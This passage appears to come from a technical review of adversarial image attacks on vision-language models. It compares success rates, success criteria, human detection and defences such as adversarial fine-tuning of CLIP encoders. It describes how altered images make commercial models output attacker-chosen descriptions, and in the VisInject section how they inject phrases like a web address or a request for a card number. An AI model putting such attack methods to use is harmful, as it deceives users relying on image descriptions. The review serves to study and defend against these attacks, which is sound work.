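Zhao, Li and colleagues tested whether people notice the larger alterations by showing participants 25 pictures altered by V2 and 25 originals, and asking them to label each one as altered or original. At ε = 16, participants spotted 42% of the altered pictures and wrongly flagged 2% of the originals. At ε = 8, they spotted 27% and wrongly flagged 7%. Participants knew that some pictures were altered, so ordinary users, who have no reason to look for alterations, would presumably spot fewer.

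### How precise the rates are

Zhao, Li and colleagues give these rates at ε = 16 in the October 2026 version of their paper. They repeated the test with 1,000 pairs for every model except Claude Sonnet 5.5.

| Victim | M-Attack, 100 pairs | V2, 100 pairs | M-Attack, 1,000 pairs | V2, 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% | 26% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% | 28% | 53% |
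| GPT-6 Luna | 24% | 76% | 32% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% | – | – |
| Grok 4.7 | 95% | 98% | 87% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 95% | 72% | 88% |

The Wilson interval shows how uncertain such rates are, by giving the range of underlying rates that are reasonably compatible with the observed one. For an observed share $\hat p$ of $n$ pairs it is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},$$

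with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. For V2's 60 successes in 100 on Astra, this gives (0.619 ± 0.098)/1.038, or about 50% to 69%. For M-Attack's 40 successes the interval is 31% to 50%. The two barely touch, so V2's advantage is probably real. FOA-Attack's 44% on the same model has an interval of 35% to 54%, which overlaps heavily with M-Attack's, so 100 pairs can't show which of those two is better.

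With 1,000 pairs, the interval for V2 on Astra narrows to 50–56%, and V2's lead over M-Attack grows from 20 to 25 points. FOA-Attack now beats M-Attack by 4 to 8 points on four of the five models, but does 8 points worse on Luna. Aligning the patches seems to help a little on most models.

Both attacks start from the same pairs, so counting the pairs on which only one attack succeeded is a better way to compare them than looking at two separate intervals. If V2 alone succeeded on 25 pairs and M-Attack alone on 5, the evidence for V2 would be much stronger than if the counts were 40 and 20, although the difference is 20 points in both cases. Zhao, Li and colleagues don't report these counts.

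Nine of the ten rates are lower in the larger test than in the smaller one. M-Attack's drop on Sol, from 40% to 26%, is about 2.7 standard errors, more than chance would normally produce. The original 100 pairs may simply be easier than average. Researchers may also have adapted their attacks to them, since several related papers use 100 pairs from the same competition dataset both to develop attacks and to report results. Li and colleagues tried several step sizes on Claude 3.5 and used the best one for their main result. This raised the rate only from 26% to 29%, but it shows that a transfer attack's settings can depend on the victim model's answers even when no individual image is made using them.

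The larger test can also change which attack looks best. On Claude 3.5, M-Attack led an older method, AnyAttack, by 29% to 23% with 100 pairs, but AnyAttack led by 21% to 19% with 1,000.

### The same attack in different hands

Several teams have tested M-Attack, so their results can be compared to see how much they depend on who does the testing. In the table, "similar captions" refers to Li and colleagues' caption comparison, with its threshold of 0.3. *SGHA-Attack* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) instead used GPT-4 to judge whether the answer matched a target text.

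| Victim | Team | Surrogates | ε | Pairs | Criterion | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Li and colleagues | 3 CLIP encoders | 16 | 100 | Similar captions | 95% |
| GPT-4o | Li and colleagues | 3 CLIP encoders | 16 | 1,000 | Similar captions | 87% |
| GPT-4o | Wang and colleagues | 3 CLIP encoders | 16 | 100 | Match with target text | 47% |
| GPT-4o | Li and colleagues | 3 CLIP encoders | 8 | 100 | Similar captions | 82% |
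| GPT-4o | Wang and colleagues | 3 CLIP encoders | 8 | 100 | Match with target text | 4% |
| Claude 3.5 | Li and colleagues | 3 CLIP encoders | 16 | 100 | Similar captions | 29% |
| Claude 3.5 | Wang and colleagues | 3 CLIP encoders | 16 | 100 | Match with target text | 7% |
| GPT-5 | Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | Several, not listed | 16 | 100 | Similar captions | 96% |
| GPT-5 | Zhao, Li and colleagues | Several, not listed | 16 | 100 | Similar captions | 98% |
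| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | Several, not listed | 16 | 100 | Similar captions | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Zhao, Li and colleagues | Several, not listed | 16 | 100 | Similar captions | 85% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zhao, Li and colleagues | Several, not listed | 16 | 100 | Similar captions | 40% |

The two results for GPT-5 agree well. Zhao, Li and colleagues ran the model at its low reasoning setting, and also got 96% at the medium setting and 93% at the high setting. So separate teams can get similar rates on a closed model when they use similar tests.

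The two results for GPT-4o at ε = 16 differ by 48 points, although the model name and budget were the same and both teams used three CLIP surrogates. Much of the gap seems to come from the criterion for success. In Wang and colleagues' test, M-Attack made the model give some wrong answer 87% of the time, close to Li and colleagues' 95%, but only about half of those wrong answers counted as the target. The wording of the question is an unlikely cause, since Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy found that four wordings changed the success rate of their own pictures by at most three points.

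At ε = 8, the success criterion can't fully explain the difference in results. Even if every wrong answer counted as a success, Wang and colleagues' rate would be 32%, compared with 82% for Li and colleagues. Wang and colleagues ran 100 steps at this budget instead of 300, and M-Attack does noticeably worse with fewer steps. They also started from different photographs and took their targets from random captions. The published results don't show how much each difference contributed.

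The choice of photographs alone can change the result. M-Attack reached 37% on Claude 3.7 with the usual pictures in Li and colleagues' test. Zhao, Li and colleagues got 48% starting from aerial photographs and 31% starting from chest X-rays.

Differences between models within one study are easier to interpret because the pictures and the judge stay the same. Zhao, Li and colleagues found rates from 24% on Luna to 95% on Grok 4.7, a range far too wide to be sampling error. Either the models themselves or the way the providers prepare the pictures must account for it.

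Comparisons between generations of models are less reliable. M-Attack's success rate on OpenAI's models fell from 98% on GPT-5 to 40% on Astra, but Zhao, Li and colleagues also changed the judge, from GPT-4o for the older models to GPT-6.1 Sol for the newer ones. A stricter judge would lower the rate even if the newer models were no more resistant to the attack. The change of judge can't explain the whole drop, though, since the rate on Grok 4.7 was 95% with the newer judge.

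For Anthropic's models, by contrast, M-Attack's success rate rose from 9% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 85% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. Different teams measured the two rates, again with different judges. But FOA-Attack's rate rose similarly, from 20% to 87%, so the increase isn't specific to M-Attack. Measuring the change properly would require testing both models on the same pictures with the same judge. Until then, the safest reading is that a low rate on one version doesn't guarantee a low rate on the next.

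Reasoning before answering has also given little protection. M-Attack's success rate was 94% on OpenAI's o1, about the same as on GPT-4o, and 35% on Claude 3.7 with extended thinking, compared with 37% without it. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because the models reason only in text and use the same vision components as the non-reasoning versions. OpenAI's o3 can also zoom into a picture, and in some tests it zoomed in on odd artefacts. Its final answer still matched the attacker's target, and V2's success rate on o3 was 98%.

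### When a rival runs the attack

In tests by Wang and colleagues, their method, SGHA-Attack, beat M-Attack on all three commercial models, for example by 79% to 47% on GPT-4o. When Zhao, Li and colleagues ran SGHA-Attack on six newer models, it never scored above 4%, while M-Attack scored between 24% and 95%.

These results may be compatible. For their commercial tests, Wang and colleagues built their method into M-Attack's framework. Zhao, Li and colleagues extended the released code from one encoder to three. They also did not have the original target pictures, which Wang and colleagues hadn't released. If the rebuilt version had no random crops, it lacked the part that made M-Attack succeed where older methods failed. A near-zero rate for a rival's attack is therefore weak evidence against that attack.

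When Zhao, Li and colleagues added two surrogates from outside the CLIP family, V2's rates rose from 60% to 73% on Astra and to 75% on Sol.

### What outsiders can't control

A service may resize or compress an upload before its encoder sees it, and the provider can change these steps without notice. Zhao, Li and colleagues tested the effect of compression by saving their finished pictures as JPEGs at a quality setting of 75. V2's success rate went from 99% to 97% on GPT-4o and from 67% to 68% on Claude 3.7, but from 97% to 82% on Gemini 2.5. Ordinary compression is therefore not a dependable defence. The experiment can't show how each service processes the picture after upload, so that processing may explain part of the difference between models.

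Random variation in the answers is another problem. Zhao, Li and colleagues queried older commercial models at temperature 0, which removes most of this randomness, but used the default settings for newer ones. With those settings, a 60% success rate on 100 pictures could mean that 60 always work or that all 100 work about 60% of the time. The second case is worse for users, because every picture would eventually deceive someone if enough people uploaded it. Submitting each picture several times would distinguish the two cases.

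Zhao, Li and colleagues report three different success rates for V2 on GPT-6 Luna in the same paper (76%, 72% and 58%), although the nominal budget, step size and number of pairs were the same. If the tests had used independent samples, a gap as large as the one between 76% and 58% would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The tests apparently used the same pairs, so the choice of pairs can't be the cause. Possible causes include randomness in the model's answers, newly generated attack pictures and an unannounced change to the model, which nobody outside OpenAI can rule out. The 18-point spread is almost as large as V2's lead over M-Attack on Astra and Sol.

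Zhao, Li and colleagues acknowledge that success rates may shift as providers update their models. They give a dated version name for o3, "o3-2025-04-16", so others can request the same version for as long as the provider offers it. Published pictures remain available for longer, and both Li and colleagues and the developers of FOA-Attack released theirs, so anyone can submit the same files to a service again next year. If the success rate changes while the files and the judge stay the same, the attack can't be the reason.

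Most of these tests use software that sends pictures directly to a model through its programming interface (API), while most people use a chat website or an app. The chat product may add hidden instructions, image tools or filters, and it may use a different version of the model. Li and colleagues publish screenshots of successful attacks in chat windows, which show that the attack can work there but not how often. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy uploaded pictures by hand, but it isn't clear how they chose them, so their results don't show how often attacks work in chat products either.

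## How the definition of success changes the result

Two teams reported different results for M-Attack on GPT-4o. If much of the gap comes from how each defined success, researchers need to test the measures of success as well as the models.

### CLIP scores and their baselines

In Zhao and colleagues' tests, an attack that did nothing would still have got a CLIP score of about 0.4. One likely reason is that answers and captions are short descriptions of scenes, which a text encoder places fairly close together.

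The baseline also depends on the encoder. BLIP-2's answers to unaltered photographs scored 0.503 under the text encoder of CLIP ViT-B/32 but only 0.349 under that of ViT-L/14. The transfer attack MF-ii raised the ViT-L/14 score to 0.449, which is still below what unaltered photographs scored under any of the other four encoders. Scores from two studies are comparable only if both studies used the same encoder and reported the score for unaltered photographs.

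Even with its baseline, an average CLIP score isn't a success rate. Suppose that a share $p$ of the answers are hits with an average score of $h$, and that the misses average $b$. The overall average is then

$$\bar s = (1-p)\,b + p\,h.$$

BLIP-2's average score was 0.452 for unaltered pictures and 0.638 after the query attack. If every miss stayed at 0.452 and every hit scored 0.8, then 53% of the answers were hits. If every hit scored 1, 34% were hits. If all the answers moved slightly towards their targets, there may have been no hits. To narrow this down, a study could have people paraphrase the target captions, then score the paraphrases to get a realistic value for $h$, the score of a hit.

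### One set of answers, four criteria

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy applied four criteria to the same answers. These are their rates for GPT-5 at ε = 16:

| Attack | Similarity of at least 0.3 | At least one keyword | At least two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 96% | 87% | 63% | 24% |
| FOA-Attack | 92% | 91% | 42% | 30% |
| VISTA-Proxy | 93% | 88% | 35% | 19% |
| VISTA-Victim | 97% | 91% | 39% | 22% |

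The similarity criterion is Li and colleagues' caption comparison. The keyword criteria also depend on a model's judgement, because GPT-4o decides whether a description mentions or implies each of the three keywords.

If a target picture has the keywords "kid", "eating" and "cake", the answer "a decorated cake on a table" matches one keyword, "a child with a cake" matches two, and "a child eating cake" matches all three. All three answers would probably reach a similarity of 0.3. The 97% for VISTA-Victim is therefore the share of answers that are at least loosely about the target, while the 22% is the share that contain all its main elements. Which figure matters depends on how much of the false description the attacker needs.

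Some answers pass the similarity test without matching any keyword, and others match a keyword but fail the similarity test. With VISTA-Victim, at least 6 of GPT-5's 100 answers were of the first kind. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 78% of answers matched a keyword but only 70% passed the similarity test, so at least 8 answers were of the second kind. A few keyword matches are probably chance, since AttackVLM with ViT-B/32 produced a keyword match in 8% of GPT-5's answers, but only 3% passed the similarity test.

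The attack that ranks first also depends on the success criterion. VISTA-Victim leads on similarity, M-Attack leads by 21 points or more on the two-keyword criterion, and FOA-Attack leads on the three-keyword criterion. Removing VISTA's map of important regions hardly changed its similarity rate on Gemini 3.5 Flash, but raised its two-keyword rate from 29% to 55%. VISTA's advantage on Claude depends much less on the criterion, because it beats the older attacks there under all four.

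Raising the similarity threshold has a similar effect. These are VISTA-Victim's rates:

| Lowest similarity that counts | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 97% | 85% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 59% | 31% |
| 0.7 | 45% | 40% | 11% |
| 0.8 | 28% | 29% | 7% |

The judge prompt in *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) assigns 0.3 to 0.5 to texts with the "same general theme but different descriptions", and 0.5 to 0.7 to texts on the same subject with a different perspective or missing details. If Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's judge used a similar scale, 39 of the 70 successes on Claude shared only a general theme with the target. The threshold also changes the comparison between models. The attack works 1.4 times as often on GPT-5 as on Claude at a threshold of 0.3, and four times as often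 at 0.7.

Even the choice to count a similarity of exactly 0.3 may change the success rate. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy count it, but Li and colleagues required a rating above 0.3. The average similarity on GPT-5 was 0.55, which is about the lowest average that the four rates in the table allow, so most scores must have been at the bottom of their bands. If the judge gave scores in tenths, at least 20 of the 97 successes scored exactly 0.3, and the stricter rule would reduce the rate to 77% or less. The average for Claude doesn't fit this pattern, so the averages and the rates may instead come from different runs.

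Researchers still use the caption comparison on the newest models. *Beyond Random Starts* (Shahgir, Khan and colleagues, 2026) applied it to GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, but with short captions. A short caption names the main subject and omits most of the details that an answer could get wrong, so the resulting rates may not be comparable with those based on full descriptions.

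### Checking the judge against people

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy had three annotators judge whether each of 300 answers matched the target, without seeing the judge's decisions. A majority of the annotators accepted 77.7% of the answers, and the judge accepted 79.3%. The majority and the judge agreed on 93.7% of individual answers.

Part of this agreement is chance, since people and the judge both accepted most answers. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

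$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both had decided independently at their own rates. A κ of 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. $p_e$ is 0.777 × 0.793 + 0.223 × 0.207, or about 0.66, and κ is 0.81. For GPT-5 alone κ is only 0.64, because acceptance rates above 90% raise the agreement expected by chance to 86%.

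This gives the judge limited support. All 300 answers came from VISTA-Proxy's pictures, so the check doesn't cover the 97% result for VISTA-Victim. The annotators also seem to have interpreted "match" loosely, since they accepted 92% of GPT-5's answers, although only 35% of those answers contained two of the three keywords.

The published figures imply that the judge passed 12 of the 67 answers that people rejected, or 18%, and failed 7 that people accepted. The rate of wrong passes must be lower for some attacks, because AttackVLM's transfer attacks never scored above 4% on the same three models. Presumably the judge errs mostly on answers that come close to the target, which a weak attack rarely produces. A human check on one attack's answers therefore doesn't validate the judge for another attack.

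*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse errors by judges that decide whether a text is harmful. Their accuracy on answers to attacks, measured against 6,642 human labels, was often close to chance, and many attack success rates were too high. The labels covered only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which made the test unusually hard. Comparing two captions is also a simpler task, so the errors in that task are probably smaller.

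### Changed answers and chosen answers

Some studies use "attack success rate" for a different event. In *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), the victim model receives an altered image and an altered text, and the attack succeeds if the model classifies them as mismatched. A high rate shows that the attack broke the link between image and text, but not that it made the model recognize any particular content in the image. Because the attack also changes the text, "mismatch" could sometimes be the right answer.

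In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) measured whether an attack changed a model's answer separately from whether the answer contained the attacker's chosen content. For each of seven phrases, such as "visit www.example.com", they optimised a picture to make open models produce that phrase whatever the user asked. A trained network then converted the picture to noise within ε = 16, which they added to seven photographs and screenshots. They asked up to four open models 15 questions about each altered image and its original, which gave 6,615 pairs of answers.

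| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| The wording changed noticeably | 66.4% |
| A judge model found a substantial or complete change | 46.6% |
| The answer contained any trace of the attacker's content | 0.756% (50 pairs) |
| The answer contained the exact phrase | 0.030% (2 pairs) |

Changes in wording were about 88 times as common as any trace of the target, and changes that the judge rated substantial were 62 times as common. Both exact matches were web addresses in answers about a screenshot of computer code, where the model Qwen2.5-VL-3B might plausibly produce one. In another case, where the target was "tell me your card number", the answer about a shipping bill included an invented account number and bank name.

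The overall figure of 66.4% mostly reflects BLIP-2's share of the test. BLIP-2 accounts for exactly a third of the pairs, and none of its answers changed, while the other three models changed 98.6% to 100% of theirs. If each model had equal weight, the figure would be 75%. Every pair compares an attacked picture with an unaltered one, so the results don't show how often random noise of the same strength would change the wording.

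Liu and Lao checked their judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, against another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, which they call a "human labeller". The two models had a kappa of 0.77 on whether an answer contained the attacker's content, but this doesn't show that a person would agree with either of them. The kappa also depends on very few positive cases. At a rate of 0.756%, a random sample of 100 pairs would contain about one positive, so Liu and Lao added ten known positives.

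Liu and Lao's success rates also come from an unusually hard task. Each picture had to work for many questions and produce a set phrase, and the attack had to still work after conversion by a network they hadn't trained for this purpose. Schlarmann and Hein also required an exact sentence and had far higher success rates, but they had full access to the model and used a single prompt for each picture. The low rate in *VisInject* is therefore due as much to the attack as to the strict criterion.

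Attacks that aim at a general description also show a much smaller gap between how often they change the answer and how often they produce the chosen one. In the SGHA-Attack paper's test of commercial models, about half of the wrong answers that M-Attack caused GPT-4o to give matched the target. Studies should report both rates, as Liu and Lao argue, but the ratio they found isn't typical of all targeted attacks.

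### Why BLIP-2 looked immune

*VisInject* found no measurable change in any of BLIP-2's 2,205 answers, even though BLIP-2 was one of the surrogates. Yet Zhao and colleagues had raised its average CLIP score by transfer, and further with queries, at half the budget. The two designs differ in several ways:

| | Zhao and colleagues | Liu and Lao |
|---|---|---|
| Budget ε | 8 | 16 |
| Alteration | Optimised for each photograph | Made from a universal picture by a trained network |
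| Target | A caption of an everyday scene | A set phrase |
| Language model in BLIP-2 | T5 | OPT |
| Picture size | 224 × 224 | 448 × 448, reduced to 224 × 224 for BLIP-2 |
| Measure | Average CLIP score | Share of changed answers |

Liu and Lao offer three explanations, which they did not test. First, the trained network may remove whatever would affect BLIP-2. Second, shrinking the picture may smooth out the noise, after which the Q-Former, BLIP-2's bridge to the language model, compresses what is left. Third, the other surrogates may have dominated the optimisation. Liu and Lao also suggest that a bottleneck like the Q-Former could itself be a defence.

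The results of Zhao and colleagues are strong evidence against that suggestion, because their pictures also passed through a Q-Former. Smoothing isn't a sufficient explanation either. The typical change in *VisInject* was about 14 colour levels. If the changes were independent, averaging four pixels into one would roughly halve that to about 7 levels, which is close to the limit of 8 that Zhao and colleagues used.

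The trained network is a more plausible cause, since it may produce noise that BLIP-2's encoder doesn't respond to. But that wouldn't easily explain why no answers changed. In the query test of Zhao and colleagues, random noise of about 8 levels must have changed some of BLIP-2's answers, or the attack would have had no differences in score to learn from. A fault in the *VisInject* software is therefore also possible. For example, the altered picture may never have reached BLIP-2, or the model may have returned the same stock answer each time. Liu and Lao published all the answers, so others can check whether they are stock answers. They also propose giving BLIP-2 the universal picture directly, which would test whether the trained network is responsible.

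The result from Zhao and colleagues is also incomplete, since they report only an average score and don't name the surrogate model. Still, BLIP-2's sports-car caption for the avocado chair shows that an attack can steer the model, even if another attack fails to.

### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat a success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. They define this probability by what counts as success, which goals the attacker might have, and what the attacker knows and can do. Two rates are comparable if it makes sense to compare the underlying probabilities and each test measures its own probability accurately. Their examples concern attempts to bypass safety rules, but the argument applies equally to attacks that cause false descriptions.

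They use a medical trial to illustrate why probabilities must be comparable. If 65% of patients survive on a new treatment and 40% on the old one, the new treatment looks better. But if the 65% is survival after two years and the 40% is survival after three, the comparison is worthless however many patients took part. Comparing a "mismatch" rate with a rate of similar captions is the same mistake.

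Accuracy is a separate requirement, because a judge is only a proxy for the criterion researchers care about. Confidence intervals cover only sampling error, so they don't help if the judge is systematically wrong. Precision isn't enough either. As Chouldechova and colleagues point out, "the response contains the word 'hibiscus'" is a perfectly precise criterion that has nothing to do with safety.

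The way a study combines repeated attempts also changes what it measures. An attack that works 20% of the time will work at least once in five independent attempts 67% of the time. *VisInject* counts each answer separately, which gives 0.030% for the exact phrase. But its two exact matches came from a set of 147 altered pictures, so up to 1.4% of the pictures produced the phrase at least once, and up to 34% may have produced some trace of the attacker's content. The per-picture figures matter more to an attacker who needs only one success.

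An attack can also fool the judge if the judge sees the altered picture. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*, used alterations within ε = 8 to inflate the scores that models gave to pictures. With LLaVA-1.5 as the judge, one score for how well a picture fits its text rose from 63.0 to 98.6 out of 100. MF-it's implausibly high scores on the attacker's own encoder are a similar case. The caption comparison avoids this problem because its judge reads only text.

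### Whether people notice the alteration

A success rate at ε = 16 means little if users can see that something is wrong with the picture. The budget limits the largest change to any colour value, but not the typical change. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) measures the typical change, in decibels:

$$\text{PSNR} = 20\log_{10}\frac{255}{\text{RMS}}$$

RMS is the root mean square of the changes in colour levels, and a higher PSNR means a smaller change. If every value changes by the full budget, the PSNR is 30.1 dB at ε = 8 and 24.0 dB at ε = 16.

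Attacks with the same budget can change an image by considerably different amounts. In Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's test, where every attack used ε = 16, the PSNR ranged from 25.6 dB for SSA-CWA to 30.2 dB for VISTA-Proxy. This means that VISTA-Proxy's typical change to a pixel value was about 8 levels, and SSA-CWA's was about 1.7 times as large. For *VisInject*, the PSNR was about 25.2 dB.

PSNR scores a change to clear sky the same as an equal change to gravel, where it is harder to see. SSIM and LPIPS are designed to come closer to human vision. SSIM does this by comparing local brightness, contrast and structure. *VIP* (2025) reports both metrics. A higher SSIM or a lower LPIPS means the altered picture is closer to the original, but neither measures the share of people who would notice the change.

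Few of these studies asked people whether they could see the alterations. Zhao and colleagues relied on LPIPS distances for one example. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy had human annotators judge the answers but used only numerical measures for the pictures. In the test with M-Attack-V2's pictures, people spotted more than a quarter of the alterations even at ε = 8, so "imperceptible" is too strong a word for either budget. The alterations in *VisInject* may be visible too, because in its only trial on GPT-4o, the model described distortion and artefacts in the picture.

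### What a study should report

A reader needs at least the following to interpret a success rate or compare it with another:

- the attacker's access, the budget, the surrogates, and the number of queries to the victim, including any used to choose settings
- how the researchers chose the original pictures and the targets, and how many they used
- the victim's exact version, the date, the question, the answer settings, and any resizing or compression before the upload
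- the full rule for success, including the judge model, its prompt, the threshold, whether a score equal to the threshold counts, and what happens to refusals and empty answers
- separate rates for changed answers and for answers that match the target, with the second at several thresholds
- the same measures for unaltered pictures and for pictures with random noise of the same strength
- whether the rate counts answers, pictures, or the best of several attempts
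- a human check on answers from each attack, with both kinds of judge error
- a measure of the typical alteration, and the share of people who noticed it
- the altered pictures and the victim's answers, so that others can apply a different criterion

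## Tests of defended models and mathematical guarantees

A provider can make these attacks harder by changing the encoder or processing each picture before it reaches the encoder. Much of the research on defending VLMs focuses on changing the encoder, because many models share the same one and a single robust replacement could protect them all.

### Training on attacked pictures

Adversarial fine-tuning continues CLIP's training on altered pictures, to limit how far a small change can move an embedding:

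$$\min_{\phi}\;\sum_i\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\phi(x_i+\delta_i)\big)$$

Here $f_\phi$ is the image encoder with weights $\phi$, and $L$ measures how badly it handles the altered image. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the alteration within ε that most increases $L$ for the current encoder, and the defender solves the outer minimum by finding weights that keep $L$ low even under that alteration. In practice, the trainer attacks each batch of images with a few rounds of PGD against the current encoder, then updates the weights before attacking the next batch.

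TeCoA, which Mao, Geng and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses class labels for the loss. If $s_k$ is the cosine similarity between the altered picture and the phrase "a photo of a [class $k$]", and $y$ is the true class, then

$$L_{\text{TeCoA}} = -\log\frac{e^{s_y}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}.$$

According to the survey *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), the idea behind TeCoA was that standard adversarial training breaks CLIP's link between pictures and texts, so the loss should include the texts.

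Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) point out two problems with TeCoA's loss in *Robust CLIP*. It protects only the phrases for the training classes, usually those of ImageNet, and may distort how the encoder relates pictures to any other text. It also ignores the length of the embedding. If fine-tuning changed an embedding from (0.6, 0.8) to (1.8, 2.4), its cosine with every text would stay the same, and so would the loss. But LLaVA multiplies the encoder's unscaled output by its trained matrix, so its language model would receive numbers three times as large as those it was trained on.

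Their own method, FARE, uses neither labels nor texts:

$$L_{\text{FARE}} = \|f_\phi(x+\delta) - f_{\phi_0}(x)\|_2^2$$

The weights $\phi_0$ of the original CLIP encoder stay frozen. The loss is small only if the new encoder's embedding of the attacked picture is close to the original encoder's embedding of the clean one. In the example above, the loss would be 4 instead of 0.

This is also why the new encoder can replace CLIP inside LLaVA. The permitted alterations include no change ($\delta = 0$), so the new encoder must also reproduce the old embeddings of clean pictures. LLaVA's matrix and language model were trained to use those embeddings, so they don't need retraining. This argument is incomplete, because LLaVA uses the patch outputs of the encoder's second-to-last layer, while FARE's loss covers only the final embedding of the whole picture. Schlarmann and colleagues found that including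 all the outputs in the loss brought no improvement, so the case for swapping encoders rests partly on experiment.

### What the new encoders withstand

Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-L/14 on ImageNet with each method, using budgets of 2 and 4 colour levels. This took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP originally. The accuracies below are averages over 13 image datasets not used in fine-tuning. The last column shows how often an attacker with full access made LLaVA-1.5 output an exact target sentence.

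| Encoder | ε in training | Unaltered | Attacked, ε = 2 | Attacked, ε = 4 | Exact sentence, ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | – | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| TeCoA | 2 | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% | 3.3% |
| FARE | 2 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% | 2.0% |
| TeCoA | 4 | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% | 0% |
| FARE | 4 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% | 0% |

FARE's main advantage is on unaltered images, where it beats TeCoA by about 7 points at both training budgets. Under attack the two are close, except in one case where TeCoA does clearly better (27.0% against 20.5%).

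The targeted results are much more impressive. The attack ran for 10,000 rounds on each picture and never succeeded against the encoders trained at ε = 4. Schlarmann and colleagues conclude that such attacks on users are "no longer possible", but their test is too small to show this. They tried six target sentences on 25 pictures each, and zero successes in 150 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.5%.

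An exact sentence is also the hardest target. The attacker could no longer dictate the model's words, but untargeted attacks still made its descriptions much worse. With the FARE encoder trained at ε = 4, LLaVA's CIDEr score on COCO photographs, which measures how well its captions agree with captions that people wrote, fell from 102.4 to 40.9 at the same budget. The caption comparison used in most tests of commercial services might have counted some of those descriptions as targeted successes. Those tests also mostly allow ε = 16, four times the largest budget here.

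### Successors, and what they trained on

Most later methods are meant to put text back into the loss without TeCoA's narrow focus on class labels. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents DAFT, which keeps FARE's loss and adds a second term that uses captions. This term requires the attacked picture to be closer, by a set margin, to its own caption than to the most similar wrong caption in the batch.

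The table compares DAFT with three older methods, all trained on COCO at ε = 4. One of the older methods, PMG-AFT, adds a term to TeCoA's objective that keeps predictions close to the original model's. The first three columns give average accuracy on 11 datasets, and the last three give LLaVA's average CIDEr score on two captioning datasets.

| Encoder | Unaltered | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | Captions, unaltered | Captions, ε = 4 | Captions, ε = 8 |
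|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 76.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 102.4 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| TeCoA | 40.4% | 26.9% | 16.5% | 64.7 | 20.9 | 12.6 |
| PMG-AFT | 40.1% | 26.5% | 16.8% | 66.1 | 20.0 | 13.2 |
| FARE | 58.3% | 37.7% | 21.6% | 82.7 | 30.6 | 18.8 |
| DAFT | 57.4% | 38.9% | 23.0% | 80.8 | 32.7 | 20.6 |

Under attack, DAFT is only 1 to 2 percentage points more accurate than FARE. Most of DAFT's robustness comes from the term it shares with FARE. At ε = 2, accuracy under attack was 33.7% with the caption term alone, 37.7% with FARE's term alone, and 38.9% with both.

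The training data seems to matter more than the loss. All 11 collections appear in both papers, and ten of them test the same things under nearly identical attacks. The published results of the 2024 FARE encoder average 62.6% on unaltered pictures, 45.9% at ε = 2 and 31.0% at ε = 4, beating DAFT on all three by 5 to 8 points. Even the 2024 version of TeCoA reaches 41.7% at ε = 2. Ordinary CLIP has almost the same accuracy in both papers (76.1% and 76.4%), so the test pictures are unlikely to explain the gap. The 2024 encoders were trained at the same budget, but on ImageNet, which is much larger than COCO. Wang, Zhang and colleagues used COCO because they had limited computing power and needed good captions. Their comparison between methods is fair, but a provider choosing an encoder today would get more protection from the 2024 FARE encoder, at least for classification.

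In *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025) trained on ImageNet pictures with captions written by an open model. Their measurements suggest that class labels are a poor guide for the attacks used in training. TeCoA's attack, which relies on labels, cut the average similarity between a picture and its label from 0.285 to 0.120, but cut the similarity to a full caption only from 0.313 to 0.203. Their own attack, which combines captions with FARE's objective, cut caption similarity to 0.091. Training on it teaches the encoder to preserve more of what the picture shows. Their encoder averaged 51.6% accuracy on unaltered pictures, against 50.3% for FARE and 43.3% for TeCoA, and they report the best average accuracy under attack at ε = 4.

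Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, attacked pictures of six animal classes using a single phrase, "a photo of a [label]". Every attack lowered the picture's similarity to that phrase, but only 64.8% lowered its similarity to richer descriptions of the animal, and only 28.6% did when the researchers also compared parts of the picture separately. Training an encoder on such attacks therefore prepares it for weaker attacks than it should. Tests that use a single phrase may likewise understate what a better attacker could do.

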